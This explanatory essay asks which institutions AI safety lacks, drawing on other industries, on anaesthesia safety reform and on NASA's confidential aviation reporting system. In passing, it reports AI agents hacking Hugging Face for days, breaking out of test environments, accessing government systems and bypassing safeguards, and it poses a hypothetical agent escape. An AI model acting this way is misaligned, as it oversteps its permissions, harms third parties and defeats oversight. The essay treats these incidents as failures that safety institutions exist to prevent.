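# Finding the Institutions AI Safety Lacks by Studying Other Industries

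## What it means for a field to lack an institution

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues goals that nobody meant it to have. People in the field do technical research, test AI models for dangerous abilities, write policy, and raise money for this work. The field is young, and the AI industry is changing quickly. Older industries that can kill people, such as nuclear power and aviation, have had decades to settle who investigates accidents, who hears about near-disasters, and who warns the others when one company finds a fault.

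*Project Tailwind*, a call for founders that the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving opened in September 2026, compares AI with aviation, medicine, and finance. It lists the bodies that certify aircraft and investigate accidents, the regulation of medical trials and the tracking of diseases, and the outside auditors and deposit insurance in finance. It claims that AI, until recently, "had nothing like that". The call is a short recruiting pitch, and whether its claim is right depends on what counts as lacking an institution.

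An institution here means a lasting organisation or rule-governed arrangement that performs a task many parties depend on. Examples include an air traffic control service and a standing agreement among neighbouring fire brigades to answer each other's calls, even though the agreement has no office or staff. The task is the institution's function, which is distinct from its legal form or name. An institution is missing when a field needs a function that nobody in it performs adequately. Runway inspection is not missing from AI, because AI doesn't need it. The definition covers functions that somebody performs badly as well as those nobody performs, but excludes any that somebody performs well under an unexpected name.

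Claims that a field has no institution of a given kind are common and hard to check. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) argues that the study of AI governance lacks both an adequate vocabulary and any institution dedicated to building one. It proposes a body of about fourteen resident scholars to do this, at $12 million a year. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from climate work, where an organisation researches how to talk to the public and shares the results for free. Its author searched for an equivalent in AI safety, including in a directory of more than 340 organisations, found none, and reasonably acknowledged that the search might have missed one. Both proposals come from people who already have a body in mind to fill the gap, which is normal but is a reason to check separately that the gap exists.

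Auditing in Brazil's capital market is a clear example of a function that was performed badly. *Strategies That Fit Emerging Markets* (Khanna, Palepu and Sinha, 2005) recounts that multinational companies setting up subsidiaries there could find accountants, but few Brazilian firms could audit to a global standard. Checking only whether Brazil had auditors would have missed this problem. Reporting standards rose quickly after the four big international audit firms opened branches in the country.

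The opposite mistake is to look only for an organization with the right name and miss others doing the work. A founder searching a directory for "AI accident investigator" would not find Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory known for technical research. Yet after AI agents belonging to OpenAI spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, Redwood's chief scientist helped conduct an independent investigation, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. One investigation by a research laboratory may well be inadequate, but it is still some of the work an accident investigator would do.

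### Voids in markets and gaps in safety

The nearest established concept is "institutional voids", a term Tarun Khanna and Krishna Palepu of Harvard Business School coined in 1997 for the absence of specialised intermediaries, regulatory systems and ways of enforcing contracts in emerging markets. Companies from rich countries hardly notice these institutions at home, but in emerging markets they find that nobody can tell them reliably what customers want and that no single firm will move their goods from end to end. They must also sift huge numbers of job applicants themselves because recruitment agencies are scarce.

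McDonald's faced this problem in Moscow in 1990. It bought most of its supplies from other companies in the United States, but it could find no local suppliers in Russia, and its European suppliers weren't interested in coming. Khanna and colleagues describe how the company imported cattle from Holland and potatoes from America, lent Russian farmers money for seed and equipment, built a 100,000-square-foot food plant and ran its own lorries. It had to take on farming and haulage itself because the institutions it normally relied on weren't there.

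Two more points from the same article apply to AI. First, voids can last for decades, as they did in the West. Second, countries that look much alike on the usual rankings can have quite different institutions. Brazil, India and China did in the early 2000s, when their suppliers, shops and capital markets worked quite differently, and companies that relied on the rankings chose the wrong strategies. A founder who picks industries to compare with AI by how dangerous they look could make the same mistake.

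Critics have attacked the idea of a void as well. Bothello, Nason and Schnyder (2019), in *Institutional voids and organization studies*, object that the term treats Western markets as the standard and overlooks functioning informal and non-market institutions. Nason and Bothello, in *Far from Void*, propose starting with the institutions that are present. Md Nazmul and Bondy (2024), in *Reframing informal institutional voids as the attempted remaking of contested social spaces*, draw on research that treats voids as places where institutions compete. None of them is writing about AI, but their advice applies to it easily enough. Researchers can list who already does what before declaring a gap, and ask whether the gap stays open because somebody prefers it that way.

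Unlike a market void, a safety gap may not come with customers ready to pay a founder to fill it. The multinationals in Brazil wanted audits and could pay for them. Khanna and Palepu later titled a book chapter *Exploiting Institutional Voids as Business Opportunities*, and the title fits most of their examples. With AI, the people who would suffer from a failure are often not the developer's customers. They may be targets of an attack, bystanders, or people who have never used the product, and they have no contract with the developer that they could cancel.

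Demand alone may therefore leave such a gap open for a long time. It can fill part of the gap, since companies that build on AI models want to know when the models will misbehave. For the rest, someone other than the ordinary buyer has to pay for the work or insist that it be done, such as a philanthropist, a government, an insurer, or an industry afraid for its reputation. For this reason, Coefficient Giving asks for "philanthropic founders", who will pursue "social good that the markets won't provide on their own".

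### Who makes up AI safety

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are central to the field as of December 2026. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Frontier developers employ many safety researchers and control the models, records and computing power that outsiders would need to check their work.

Some governments have set up institutes that study and test AI systems. Britain's AI Security Institute also funds research. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI follow human intent, with over £15 million, and it later announced the first 60 grants and a total of £27 million. The fund's backers include Canada's equivalent institute, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.

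Independent evaluators and research groups also work outside both companies and governments. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test what models can do and whether they deceive the people running them, while the research groups have wider interests. Their independence depends partly on who funds them. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, raised over $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists FAR.AI's main supporters, including Coefficient Giving and a fund backed by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body.

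That funder, Coefficient Giving (known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy), committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on course for more than $1 billion in 2026. Smaller funders tend to give organisations their first grants. Manifund, an open grant platform described in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, can process a grant in days, and *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* makes the sensible point that large grants to established organisations depend on the earlier, small grants that got them started.

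More money is probably coming, and much of it will come from AI companies' shares. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, September 2026) reported that the next wave of safety funding depended on stock-market listings. Anthropic has since listed. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity.

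Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the frontier developers lost, say, 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that several of the field's older donors are heavily exposed to AI too. One person Chen consulted passed on an estimate from Anthropic's model Claude that put the chance of such a loss at 10%, and would have guessed higher. An inspector whose budget rises and falls with the share price of the companies it inspects is in an awkward position even if nobody pressures it.

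Incubators help people start organisations. *Introducing 11 New AI Safety Organizations* presents the eleven that took part in a London programme that Catalyze ran in the winter of 2024–25. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that houses more than 25 organisations, will take in three to six founding teams for six months from January 2027. It charges nothing and takes no equity, and it expects most teams to arrive with funding. The projects it would like to see include independent oversight of developers and ways to verify their commitments, although it stresses that the list is only a sketch.

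### Why founders matter

New institutions need founders, and people in AI safety have argued for years over whether the field has enough of them. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Marius Hobbhahn (2023) argued for new organizations on the grounds that the field had more talent than it could employ. Hobbhahn had recently started Apollo Research and had more good applicants than places. Hobbhahn guessed that the whole field had 2 to 20 times as many capable people as jobs for them. The low figure counted people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the high figure also included those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring. Hobbhahn acknowledged having no solid method for these estimates.

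The second step in the argument was that little would be lost even if more than half of the new organisations collapsed, because many of their staff would otherwise have done no safety work and some would have worked on making AI more powerful.

Some people replied that the field was short of good research plans and mentors, so new organisations would have nothing to do and nobody to teach them. Hobbhahn answered that people learn to lead research by leading it. A harder objection was that a safety organisation can end up speeding up AI development. Hobbhahn conceded this risk and had already cited OpenAI, which had received a large early grant from Open Philanthropy. One commenter added that every extra organisation is another place where dangerous information can leak, and preferred new teams inside existing organisations.

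The reply that mattered most in practice came from a senior program officer at Open Philanthropy, then the only person there working mainly on grants for technical safety research. The officer wrote that seeding new organisations, especially under young founders, "often leads to complications", and the funder set a higher bar for it than for paying the same person to study or change careers.

Three years later the position has almost reversed. The same funder now sees helping to create organisations that ought to exist as part of its job. It approved a first $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the opening conversation, and Coefficient Giving reports more promising projects than people to work on them. Hobbhahn's surplus is best read as a description of 2023. The argument also doesn't identify which institutions are missing, because unplaced researchers are evidence that a field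 could hold more organisations, but not of which tasks are going undone. For example, a dozen more laboratories studying the insides of language models would have employed many researchers, but AI accidents would still have gone uninvestigated.

Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, asks who starts organisations rather than how many there are. Ryan Kidd helps run MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers under mentors. Kidd argues that the field gives its highest status, and often its best pay, to researchers and prolific writers, so people who might build organisations do research instead or go elsewhere. Kidd adds that the cautious, theoretical people most worried about AI risk seldom enjoy launching things. The main evidence is that applications from would-be mentors at MATS were growing 1.5 times a year, and those from trainees even faster, while the number of working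 researchers grew only 1.25 times a year. Kidd declares an obvious conflict of interest and fairly calls the piece "a lot of hot takes". The figures show a shortage of places and are consistent with founders having low status, but they don't demonstrate that founders do.

Kidd argued in the essay that a growing field can protect its quality by keeping its standards high. In a long rebuttal in the comments, a critic replied that some of the people the field turns away don't leave, but learn to game the selection or press for lower standards. Kidd pointed out that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. But the acceptance rate would also fall if the critic were right, so these figures do little to resolve the disagreement.

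The critic's other objection, that "we don't have the forces of the market on our side", seems stronger. An ordinary start-up that makes something useless runs out of customers, but a safety organisation can go on for years if its funders like it. Its founder therefore needs a good independent understanding of the problem, and encouraging more founders who lack one may only produce companies that sell training material to the big developers. Kidd answered that he knew of only two such companies that had come out of AI safety, compared with roughly 150 organisations promoting it. This is somewhat reassuring about outright harm, but it doesn't show how many of the 150 do work that would be missed. Without paying customers, a safety gap can persist, and it is also hard to tell whether a new organisation has filled it.

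### Four industries to compare

The institutions other fields have found they needed are one source of outside evidence. Four fields come up most often below, and each resembles AI in a different way.

A small number of companies run nuclear power plants, whose worst accidents are very rare and very large. An accident at one plant turns the public against all of them, so every operator has a stake in how its competitors behave.

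Aviation has so many flights that small failures occur often enough to study before they combine into a crash. Passengers and crew die in the same accidents, so both have a direct interest in safety.

Biosecurity aims to keep dangerous pathogens from escaping or reaching people who would use them as weapons. It is more a concern shared by laboratories, suppliers and governments than an industry. The same knowledge and materials can be used for medicine or for an attack, and an outbreak may harm people a continent away from whoever caused it.

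Cybersecurity protects computer systems against opponents who study the defences and adapt. A flaw in widely used software exposes everyone who runs it, so even rival companies have reason to warn each other.

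## How to find a gap by comparing industries

One way to find missing institutions is to start with a failure, work out which tasks would prevent it, and only then look at how other industries get those tasks done. This works better than listing the institutions that aviation or nuclear power has and crossing off those AI has too, because the remaining list would include many that AI has no use for and miss any need that older industries never had. The comparison takes seven steps.

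1. Name the failure. "AI accidents" is too vague. An example of the right size is that one developer's agent breaks out of a test environment, the developer fixes the hole without telling anybody, and a month later a rival's agent gets out the same way.
2. List the functions that would prevent it. Here somebody has to notice the escape, work out how it happened, warn the rival, and check that the rival has acted.
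3. For each of several industries, record who performs each function, who pays, and why people cooperate. The question about cooperation is easy to skip, because in an industry where the institution has run for decades cooperation looks natural. Somebody once had to give people a reason to do it.
4. Check whether AI already has the function under another name. This means asking people who do the work as well as searching directories.
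5. List the supporting conditions, which are the things outside an institution without which it would not work, such as legal immunity or an insurer's demand.
6. Ask whether a founder can supply or replace each condition. No founder can grant legal immunity, but one might replace some of it by removing names from reports before anyone else reads them.
7. Test a rough version with one real user, such as a developer's security team or an insurer, and see whether that user does anything differently as a result.

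### Choosing which industries to compare

A comparable industry is one whose safety problem has causes and incentives similar to AI's. The psychologist Dedre Gentner's 1983 theory of analogy, called structure mapping, explains why causes matter more than appearances. She argued that a good analogy carries over the relations between things and leaves out their individual attributes. Comparing an atom to the solar system carries over the idea that a small body orbits a larger one because a force attracts it, but not the sun's heat or yellow color. Gentner added that people prefer relations that form a system, especially a system of causes. The sun is also hotter than the planets, but the analogy leaves out that relation because the sun's heat doesn't cause them to orbit it.

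A founder might benefit from knowing why nuclear operators tolerate inspection by their competitors. They do so because an accident at one plant hurts every operator. If AI developers don't expect to suffer for one another's accidents, they lack this reason to tolerate inspection. Broad similarities between the technologies, such as that both frighten people and cost a great deal to build, don't help a founder.

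Superficial similarities sway people's judgement without their noticing. *Strategy Making in Novel and Complex Worlds* (Gavetti, Levinthal and Rivkin, 2005) describes a experiment published in 1981 on Stanford students of international conflict. Each student advised on an invented crisis in which an aggressive neighbour threatened a small democracy. Some read that the president came from New York, like Franklin Roosevelt, and that refugees were fleeing in boxcars. Others read that the president came from Texas, like Lyndon Johnson, and that the refugees were in small boats. Students whose version recalled the Second World War were significantly more likely to recommend force. Yet when the experimenter asked how much the crisis resembled that war and how much it resembled Vietnam, the two groups gave identical answers. This is a good reason to write down the causes of the failure before thinking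 of any industry to compare.

Businesses also make the mistake of focusing on the similarities between industries and overlooking the differences. After apparent success in trading gas and electricity, the American company Enron looked for other markets with features such as fragmented demand, opaque prices and rapid change. It chose internet bandwidth, among others. According to Gavetti and colleagues, Enron overlooked that bandwidth didn't suit the standard contracts that made gas easy to trade, that the technology was unproven, and that the telephone companies dominating the market resented its arrival. The venture was a disaster. They also observe that Enron started with a solution and looked for problems to apply it to, while most of the other managers they describe started with a problem. People who admire air accident investigators and want AI to have them too are also closer to starting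 with a solution, perhaps without realising it.

One protection against a misleading analogy is to write down each premise that made the original succeed and check whether it holds in the new case. Glenn Carroll and Jesper Sørensen teach this procedure at Stanford's business school, as Levitt (2025) reports in *Tapping Into the Incomparable Power of a Good Analogy*. A group of Australian executives tried it on the claim that Rover was the "Uber of dog-walking". They had assumed that Rover sent a walker on demand, but customers had to book ahead. A better analogy, from a former student at a rideshare company, used a Mexican cement company to explain why one firm tended to dominate wheelchair-accessible rides in each city. Both businesses need expensive specialised equipment that can serve only a limited market, so whoever invests first tends to be the only survivor. A founder in AI safety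 should expect some useful comparisons to look as unpromising at first as the one between cement and taxis.

Gavetti and colleagues also tested analogy in a computer simulation. Each simulated industry has many detailed choices, grouped into broad policies, and every combination of choices has a score. A firm entering a new industry compares it with the industries it knows on whichever characteristics the firm considers, copies the broad policies from the closest match, and then improves the details one at a time. Firms that knew more industries did steadily better. Knowing each industry in depth added little. A firm that had explored a quarter of the options in each policy area did about as well as one that had explored them all. Neither kind of knowledge helped firms much if they compared industries on the wrong characteristics.

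The simulation also compared firms that stuck to the borrowed policies with firms that could change them. Firms that could change them did no worse when the analogy was good, but sticking to a poor analogy usually left a firm worse off than searching freely with no analogy. These results follow from the rules of an artificial world, so they are weak evidence about real founders, but it is still sensible to look at several industries and be ready to change the policies they suggest.

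### Copying the form without the function

Someone who chooses the right industry to study can still copy the wrong part of it. Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study why government reforms fail in poor countries, call this mistake isomorphic mimicry. The idea comes from biology, where a harmless snake can be protected by having the colours of a venomous one. The three researchers argue that governments do something similar when they pass model laws and set up agencies that look like those of well-run states. Donors reward the resemblance, so the agencies survive whether or not they do their jobs. The researchers recommend starting from a problem that local people recognise, trying small changes, and keeping the ones that work.

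AI safety could make the same mistake, since much of it runs on donors' money. Suppose a founder sets up a confidential reporting line for AI researchers, modelled on aviation's, and publishes an annual report. If researchers still expect to lose their jobs for using the line, it has the form of a reporting system but not the function. Its funders could easily miss this, because few reports could mean either that little is going wrong or that researchers are afraid to use it.

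It is easy to copy an institution only superficially, because the parts that make it work are often hidden. Gavetti and colleagues give the example of Circuit City, an American electronics chain. Competitors could see its wide selection and no-haggling policy, but not the pay schemes and information technology that made them possible. In their simulation, a firm borrows only broad policies, which may partly explain why deep knowledge helped so little. A founder also has to get the details right. So it makes sense to survey many industries quickly, pick one or two institutions, and then spend a long time with people who have worked in them, asking what would have to go wrong for the institution to stop working.

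### How anaesthetists borrowed from aviation

Anaesthetists went through most of these steps in the 1970s and 1980s. The failure was that patients died or suffered brain damage because of avoidable mistakes. In one case, an anaesthetist meant to turn off the nitrous oxide at the end of an operation but turned off the oxygen instead, leaving the patient in a coma. Researchers had studied deaths under anaesthesia for some 20 years, but according to *Looking back on the anesthesia critical incident studies*, they had paid little attention to how errors came about, and nobody had studied the process of error in harmless cases as well as harmful ones. The field lacked a way to learn from mistakes, including those caught in time.

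Other fields had the critical-incident method, which asks practitioners to describe events that harmed someone or could have. *Critical Incidents during Anesthesia and Early Post-Anesthetic Period* traces the method to work with military pilots. Anaesthesia and aviation were a good comparison in Gentner's sense because an anaesthetist, like a pilot, watches instruments through long uneventful stretches and has very little time to react when something goes wrong. As a result, small slips are common in both jobs and disasters are rare.

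Jeffrey Cooper, a bioengineer at Massachusetts General Hospital, adapted the method with several colleagues. For *Preventable anesthesia mishaps* (1978), they conducted 47 interviews with staff and trainee anaesthetists at one teaching hospital and collected descriptions of 359 preventable incidents. They sorted the details into 23 categories and used a computer to search for patterns. Human error was involved in 82% of the incidents, and outright equipment failure in only 14%. The incidents included disconnected breathing tubes, accidental changes to the gas flow and errors with drug syringes. Badly designed equipment, inexperience, haste and poor communication had contributed to many of the human errors, and a hospital can address all of these.

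The study relied on what people at a single hospital remembered, so it could show which kinds of mishap deserved attention but not how often they happened. The team then extended it to four hospitals. *An analysis of major errors and equipment failures in anesthesia management* (Cooper, Newbower and Kitz, 1984) drew on interviews with 139 anaesthetists, trainees and nurse-anaesthetists, who described more than 1,000 incidents.

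Outside pressure gave the profession a reason to act on these findings. Gaba (2000), in *Anaesthesiology as a model for patient safety in health care*, recounts that the cost of malpractice insurance for American anaesthetists soared in the 1970s and 1980s, and that cover might have become unavailable. In April 1982 the television programme *20/20* told viewers that 6,000 patients would die or suffer brain damage under anaesthesia that year. Cooper (2007), in *The APSF*, writes that many patients who arrived for surgery the next day asked whether the staff would be using an oxygen analyser. Cooper thinks that in most cases the staff probably would not have been using one.

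Ellison Pierce, who became president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists in 1983, saw that accidents and insurance costs had the same solution. In October 1984, Pierce, Cooper and Cooper's department head, Richard Kitz, brought 50 people to Boston for a symposium on preventable deaths and injuries. The symposium's official report, reprinted in part in APSF (2002), described an "extraordinary dearth of data" and participants' worries about the legal consequences of a minimum standard for monitoring patients. After the symposium, Pierce proposed an independent foundation to a small group who had stayed behind. His proposal led to the founding of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF) in October 1985.

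According to Eichhorn (2010), in *The APSF at 25*, the anaesthetists' society gave the APSF $100,000. The equipment company Ohmeda also gave money, as did a foundation connected with another equipment company, Puritan Bennett. The chief executives of both companies and the head of Harvard's liability insurer sat on the seven-person executive committee. The wider board included nurse-anaesthetists, drug companies and the US Food and Drug Administration. Pierce wanted the APSF outside the society's control so that it could move quickly and talk openly about the sensitive subject of accidents.

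The founders took a way of asking questions from aviation, but not its government investigators or licensing rules, and built the rest around what their own profession needed. They started with a free newsletter, which went to 45,000 people in March 1986, and a small programme of research grants. They left standards to the anaesthetists' society, which was already working on them and adopted them in 1986 with the foundation's backing. To run the grants they recruited Arthur Keats, who doubted that credible research on the subject was possible. Cooper explains that they wanted a sceptic to make sure they "didn't fool ourselves". They also misjudged demand at least once, and had to cancel a grand conference on anaesthesia safety because almost nobody signed up. Testing with real users is supposed to reveal this kind of mistake.

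The foundation took money from equipment makers, and accounts of whether it promoted particular technologies seem to conflict. Cooper thinks its strong support for pulse oximetry, which uses a clip-on sensor to measure the oxygen in a patient's blood, was probably the most important thing it did early on. But in *Tribute to Dr. Takuo Aoyagi, inventor of pulse oximetry*, one of the founders insists that they were careful not to promote particular technologies, because some of the manufacturers were donors.

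### Did it save lives?

People usually say the foundation saved a great many lives. A report by the American Institute of Medicine, quoted in *Patient Safety It's in Our Heritage*, said anaesthetic deaths had fallen from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 200,000 or 300,000, at least a 40-fold drop, and gave the foundation part of the credit. Eichhorn, who edited the foundation's newsletter, claims a 10- to 20-fold fall in deaths and catastrophic injuries among healthy patients having routine anaesthetics. But Lagasse (2002), in *Anesthesia safety*, reviewed death rates published from 1966 to 2000, added data from two university practices, and concluded that mortality had stayed roughly stable in recent decades.

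Part of the disagreement is over which deaths to count. The largest attempt to settle it, *Perioperative and anaesthetic-related mortality in developed and developing countries* (Bainbridge, Martin and colleagues, 2012), pooled 87 studies covering more than 21 million anaesthetics. It separated deaths due only to anaesthesia from deaths to which anaesthesia contributed, and the two series show quite different patterns.

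| Deaths per million anaesthetics | Before the 1970s | 1970s–80s | 1990s–2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due only to anaesthesia, all countries | 357 | 52 | 34 |
| Due only to anaesthesia, more developed countries | 357 | 32 | 25 |
| Anaesthesia contributed, more developed countries | 684 | 234 | 85 |

In the more developed countries, deaths due only to anaesthesia had fallen by about 90% before the foundation could have had much effect. The later drop from 32 to 25 is small enough that the margins of error overlap. But deaths to which anaesthesia contributed kept falling steeply even as patients got sicker, so the safety movement may well have helped there. Bainbridge and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from monitoring, training, new drugs or choosing patients more carefully, because the studies had not recorded enough detail.

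The evidence for the new monitors is also weaker than their reputation suggests. A review of trials cited in *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* found that pulse oximetry cut episodes of low blood oxygen by 33% to 67% but had no statistically significant effect on deaths. Deaths are so rare that none of the trials was big enough to detect an effect on them. *The impact of “To Err Is Human” on patient safety in anesthesiology* argues that research on human error did far more for patients than technology alone, but the two are hard to separate because the research led people to adopt the technology.

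There is better evidence that the foundation performed its function. Gaba, who was its secretary and so not a neutral judge, counts 159 publications from about $1.5 million of grants over 13 years. He thinks the researchers it brought into the subject mattered more than their findings. Insurers' payouts for anaesthetic accidents also fell sharply by the early 1990s. A founder can reasonably conclude that a small organisation made learning from errors a normal part of a profession, but the figures don't support the stronger claim that it caused most of the fall in deaths.

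### Recent lists of what AI lacks

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten "critical gaps" in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. As the method recommends, it starts from actual failures, in which AI agents have broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. At its opening session in October, the committee had also heard from people close to the problem, first former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then four large developers, and then the AI Security Institute and senior officials, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

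Several of the gaps, however, are missing legal powers. To use the list, a founder has to identify the function each power serves and then ask what anyone could do to serve it without a new law.

| The committee's gap | The function behind it | What a founder could do without new law |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | Deciding how much risk to accept | Draft thresholds for government to adopt or reject |
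| Statutory powers for access to models | Letting outsiders test models before release | Test by agreement, as the AI Security Institute does |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Checking what developers say | Most of it, if developers grant access |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | Preventing accidents inside a developer | Inspect by invitation |
| Safety evidence before release | Making the developer show that a model is safe enough | Develop the methods and review volunteers |
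| Mandatory incident reporting | Learning from failures | Run a voluntary scheme |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Stopping a dangerous system | Very little beyond giving warning |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Keeping dangerous models from becoming permanently available | Test models beforehand |
| Liability and redress | Compensating victims and making developers bear the cost | Help victims bring cases under existing law |
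| Protection for whistleblowers | Getting insiders' warnings to people who can act | Provide legal advice and financial support |

"Mandatory incident reporting" is an example of naming a form instead of a function. Parliament could require reports and still learn little if companies wrote them to satisfy their lawyers, and the field might learn more from a voluntary scheme that engineers trusted. But a legal requirement does matter for a developer that would never volunteer, and the committee has a strong point here. It calls the AI Security Institute's work invaluable but stresses that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation can't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, hear about incidents, or prevail when its assessment differs from the company's. These functions exist but lack the supporting condition of legal force.

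A different parliamentary committee, concerned with human rights, had found one of the same gaps two months earlier. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes a patchy set of laws with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them, so people harmed by AI may get no redress. It adds that large developers are too free to pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems. Two inquiries with different concerns that both find a function missing are better evidence of a gap than either one alone.

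The proposal for an AI equivalent of Climate Outreach, the British climate communication organisation, does well on the fourth step, checking for an existing equivalent. The comparison is weaker, because it rests on one other field and the conditions that make such an organisation useful there may not hold in AI. The basic science of climate change has long been settled, but AI researchers still disagree in public about how large the danger is and when it will arrive, so a carefully tested message could be out of date by the time a campaign uses it. A founder could find out cheaply whether tested messages are useful by testing some for one campaigning group and watching whether the group changes what it tells people.

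The Technology Policy Institute's plan for a resident institute, modelled on the American research organisation RAND, specifies a staff and a budget, which are details of form. RAND began in 1946 with a paying client, the US Army Air Forces, that urgently wanted answers to its questions. The equivalent for AI governance would be a ministry or company that would act differently if it had a better vocabulary. A founder who finds one can start with that client and two or three scholars. Hiring a full staff probably won't create such a client if none exists.

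People in the field also post lists of project ideas on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and incubators such as Constellation publish similar lists. A typical entry describes, in a paragraph or so, an organisation that somebody would like to exist. The lists are an easy way to collect candidates, and their writers often know the field well, but entries seldom have room to explain who would pay, why developers would cooperate, and which supporting conditions the organisation would need. The lists also go out of date quickly. A large funder can now back a new institute within weeks, so somebody may already be filling a gap that was open a few months ago, and a founder should ask around before starting.

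## Confidential reporting of near misses

People have proposed a confidential reporting system for AI since at least 2022, usually with aviation as the model. Such a system collects near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The recipient knows who sent each report and promises not to tell anyone else, so an analyst can call the sender to ask what happened next, which isn't possible with an anonymous tip.

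Someone who reports a near miss is often describing their own mistake, whereas a whistleblower accuses somebody else of wrongdoing, usually an employer, who tends to fight back. Workers at American nuclear plants complained 687 times between 2010 and 2016 of retaliation for raising safety concerns. The regulator investigated about a third of these complaints and upheld none, according to the Better Government Association's *'Nobody Really Cares'*. Mandatory incident reports come from the company, whose lawyers will probably read them first, and public incident databases mostly list events that have already been in the news.

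The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* blurs these distinctions. It proposes a confidential database like aviation's, but for AI professionals to raise "ethical concerns", which is closer to whistleblowing. Aviation worked hardest to get reports of mistakes that raise no ethical concern, such as a pilot misreading a chart.

### The warning that reached only one airline

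On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport near Washington in cloud. The crew misunderstood an ambiguous instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the mountain. The United crew had told their company, which had recently started an internal reporting programme, and United had warned its own pilots.

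United had also told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, according to Finlayson and Ims's *Nuclear-Power-Safety Reporting System* (1983) and NASA (2017). The warning still didn't reach TWA's pilots, because nobody had the job of passing it on. A duty to report to the government would therefore not have been enough to save them.

The FAA had already tried to collect reports in the late 1960s, when it ran a scheme for near collisions in the air and promised not to punish anyone who reported one. Few pilots believed the promise. After the TWA crash, the accident investigators recommended a national system, and the FAA started one in April 1975 that offered limited immunity. Pilots distrusted that one too, because the FAA could suspend their licences and they didn't trust it to be neutral about reports in which they admitted breaking its rules.

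The FAA then asked NASA to take the reports instead. NASA did research on human error and had no power to punish pilots. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976, with the FAA paying most of the cost. AOPA, an association of private pilots, credits James Dow, then the FAA's deputy administrator, with insisting on strong incentives such as the immunity, despite a "significant bureaucratic battle".

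Sending reports to NASA instead of the FAA made a large difference. In *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976) counted 1,464 reports in the first three months, and more than 99% of the relevant ones included the sender's name. The terms and the publicity also changed, so the effect of the new recipient can't be isolated, but the FAA's own schemes had offered immunity and failed.

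### What happens to a report

In the system's early years, a pilot or controller filled in a single postage-paid sheet. It had boxes for details such as the weather and the phase of flight, space to describe what happened, and a strip at the top for a name and telephone number.

At NASA, a lawyer who was also a pilot read each report first. NASA sent reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the accident investigators, with the names still attached, so the promise of confidentiality covered neither. The lawyer did not look for breaches of the FAA's rules, and the FAA had agreed that NASA would not pass them on.

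The report then went to an analyst, often a retired airline pilot or controller, who telephoned the sender if anything was unclear. Once satisfied, the analyst blotted out any other identifying details, cut off the strip and posted it back to the sender. NASA kept no copy of the name. By 1983 NASA had received more than 32,000 reports, and Finlayson and Ims found no known breach of confidentiality.

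The returned strip was also a receipt that the sender could use if the FAA heard of the same event from someone else. The FAA might still record a violation, but it would impose no fine or suspension if

- the violation was inadvertent,
- it involved no accident or crime,
- the FAA had taken no enforcement action against that person in the previous five years, and
- the person could prove having sent the report within ten days.

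The FAA does not use the reports to build cases, and it waives penalties only for violations it discovered some other way. This gives pilots a selfish reason to report, because anyone who suspects they have broken a rule can get some protection by reporting it quickly. At first, the waivers seemed to have little effect on enforcement. In the first three months, the FAA asked NASA 169 times whether it had a report about a particular event, and NASA had a report in 16 of those cases.

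Alerts about urgent problems go to whoever can fix them, such as an airport manager or the FAA. In one early case, pilots couldn't reliably find out whether an artillery range in Kansas was in use, and the reporter described seven recent occurrences. The local flight information office had no standard procedure for checking, and it agreed to ask the regional control centre at the start of each day.

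Billings and colleagues also recorded what happened to the first 130 alerts. The FAA and others answered 108 of them and reported action on 70. In 19 of those cases, somebody had started fixing the problem before the alert arrived, so at most 51 alerts prompted new action. That is still a good result for three months' work by a new office.

The rest of the reports go into a database that researchers search for patterns. NASA also prints instructive stories in a monthly bulletin called *Callback*, which went to more than 80,000 people in the early 2000s. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* argues that this feedback matters far more than efficient collection, because people keep reporting when they can see that somebody uses their reports.

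The system grew from about 3,000 reports a year to 32,000 by 1997, and in recent years has received roughly 100,000 a year. Connell (2016), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, put the total at over 1.3 million. In the early 1980s the system cost only about $1.5 million a year, or roughly $200 a report, partly because the retired pilots worked as part-time consultants.

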